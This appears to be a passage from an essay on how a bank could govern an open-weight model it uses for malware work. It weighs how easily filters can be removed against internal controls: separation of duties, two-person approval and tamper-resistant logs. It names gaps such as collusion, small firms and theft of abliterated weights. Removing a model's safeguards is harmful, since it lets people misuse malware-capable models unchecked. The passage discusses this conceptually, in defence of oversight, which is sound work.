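Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the filters around it, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. On this view, a policy layer offers little protection, because the bank could remove it once it became inconvenient.

A bank, though, can discipline staff who switch off a filter. It can give control of the filters and logs to people outside the malware team, require two people to approve changes, and send the logs to a system that the analysts can't edit. An analyst who wanted to misuse the model would then need an accomplice or have to break into another system. If someone did turn off a filter, the bank would have a record of who did it.

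This only works if the bank separates those roles in practice. In a company with three employees, the person using the model may also control its filters and logs, so the logs would do little to deter misuse. Senior managers at a large bank could also agree among themselves to weaken the controls. An outside auditor might discover this, but probably not until later.

Internal controls also don't apply to copies outside the bank, so an employee who steals the altered weights gets a model with no filters or logs. Theft of an abliterated copy of an ordinary Qwen model may add little danger, since people can already download similar files. A model that the bank had trained to be unusually good at writing malware would be much more dangerous, so the bank should restrict access to the weights as well as to the service, and shouldn't publish them.
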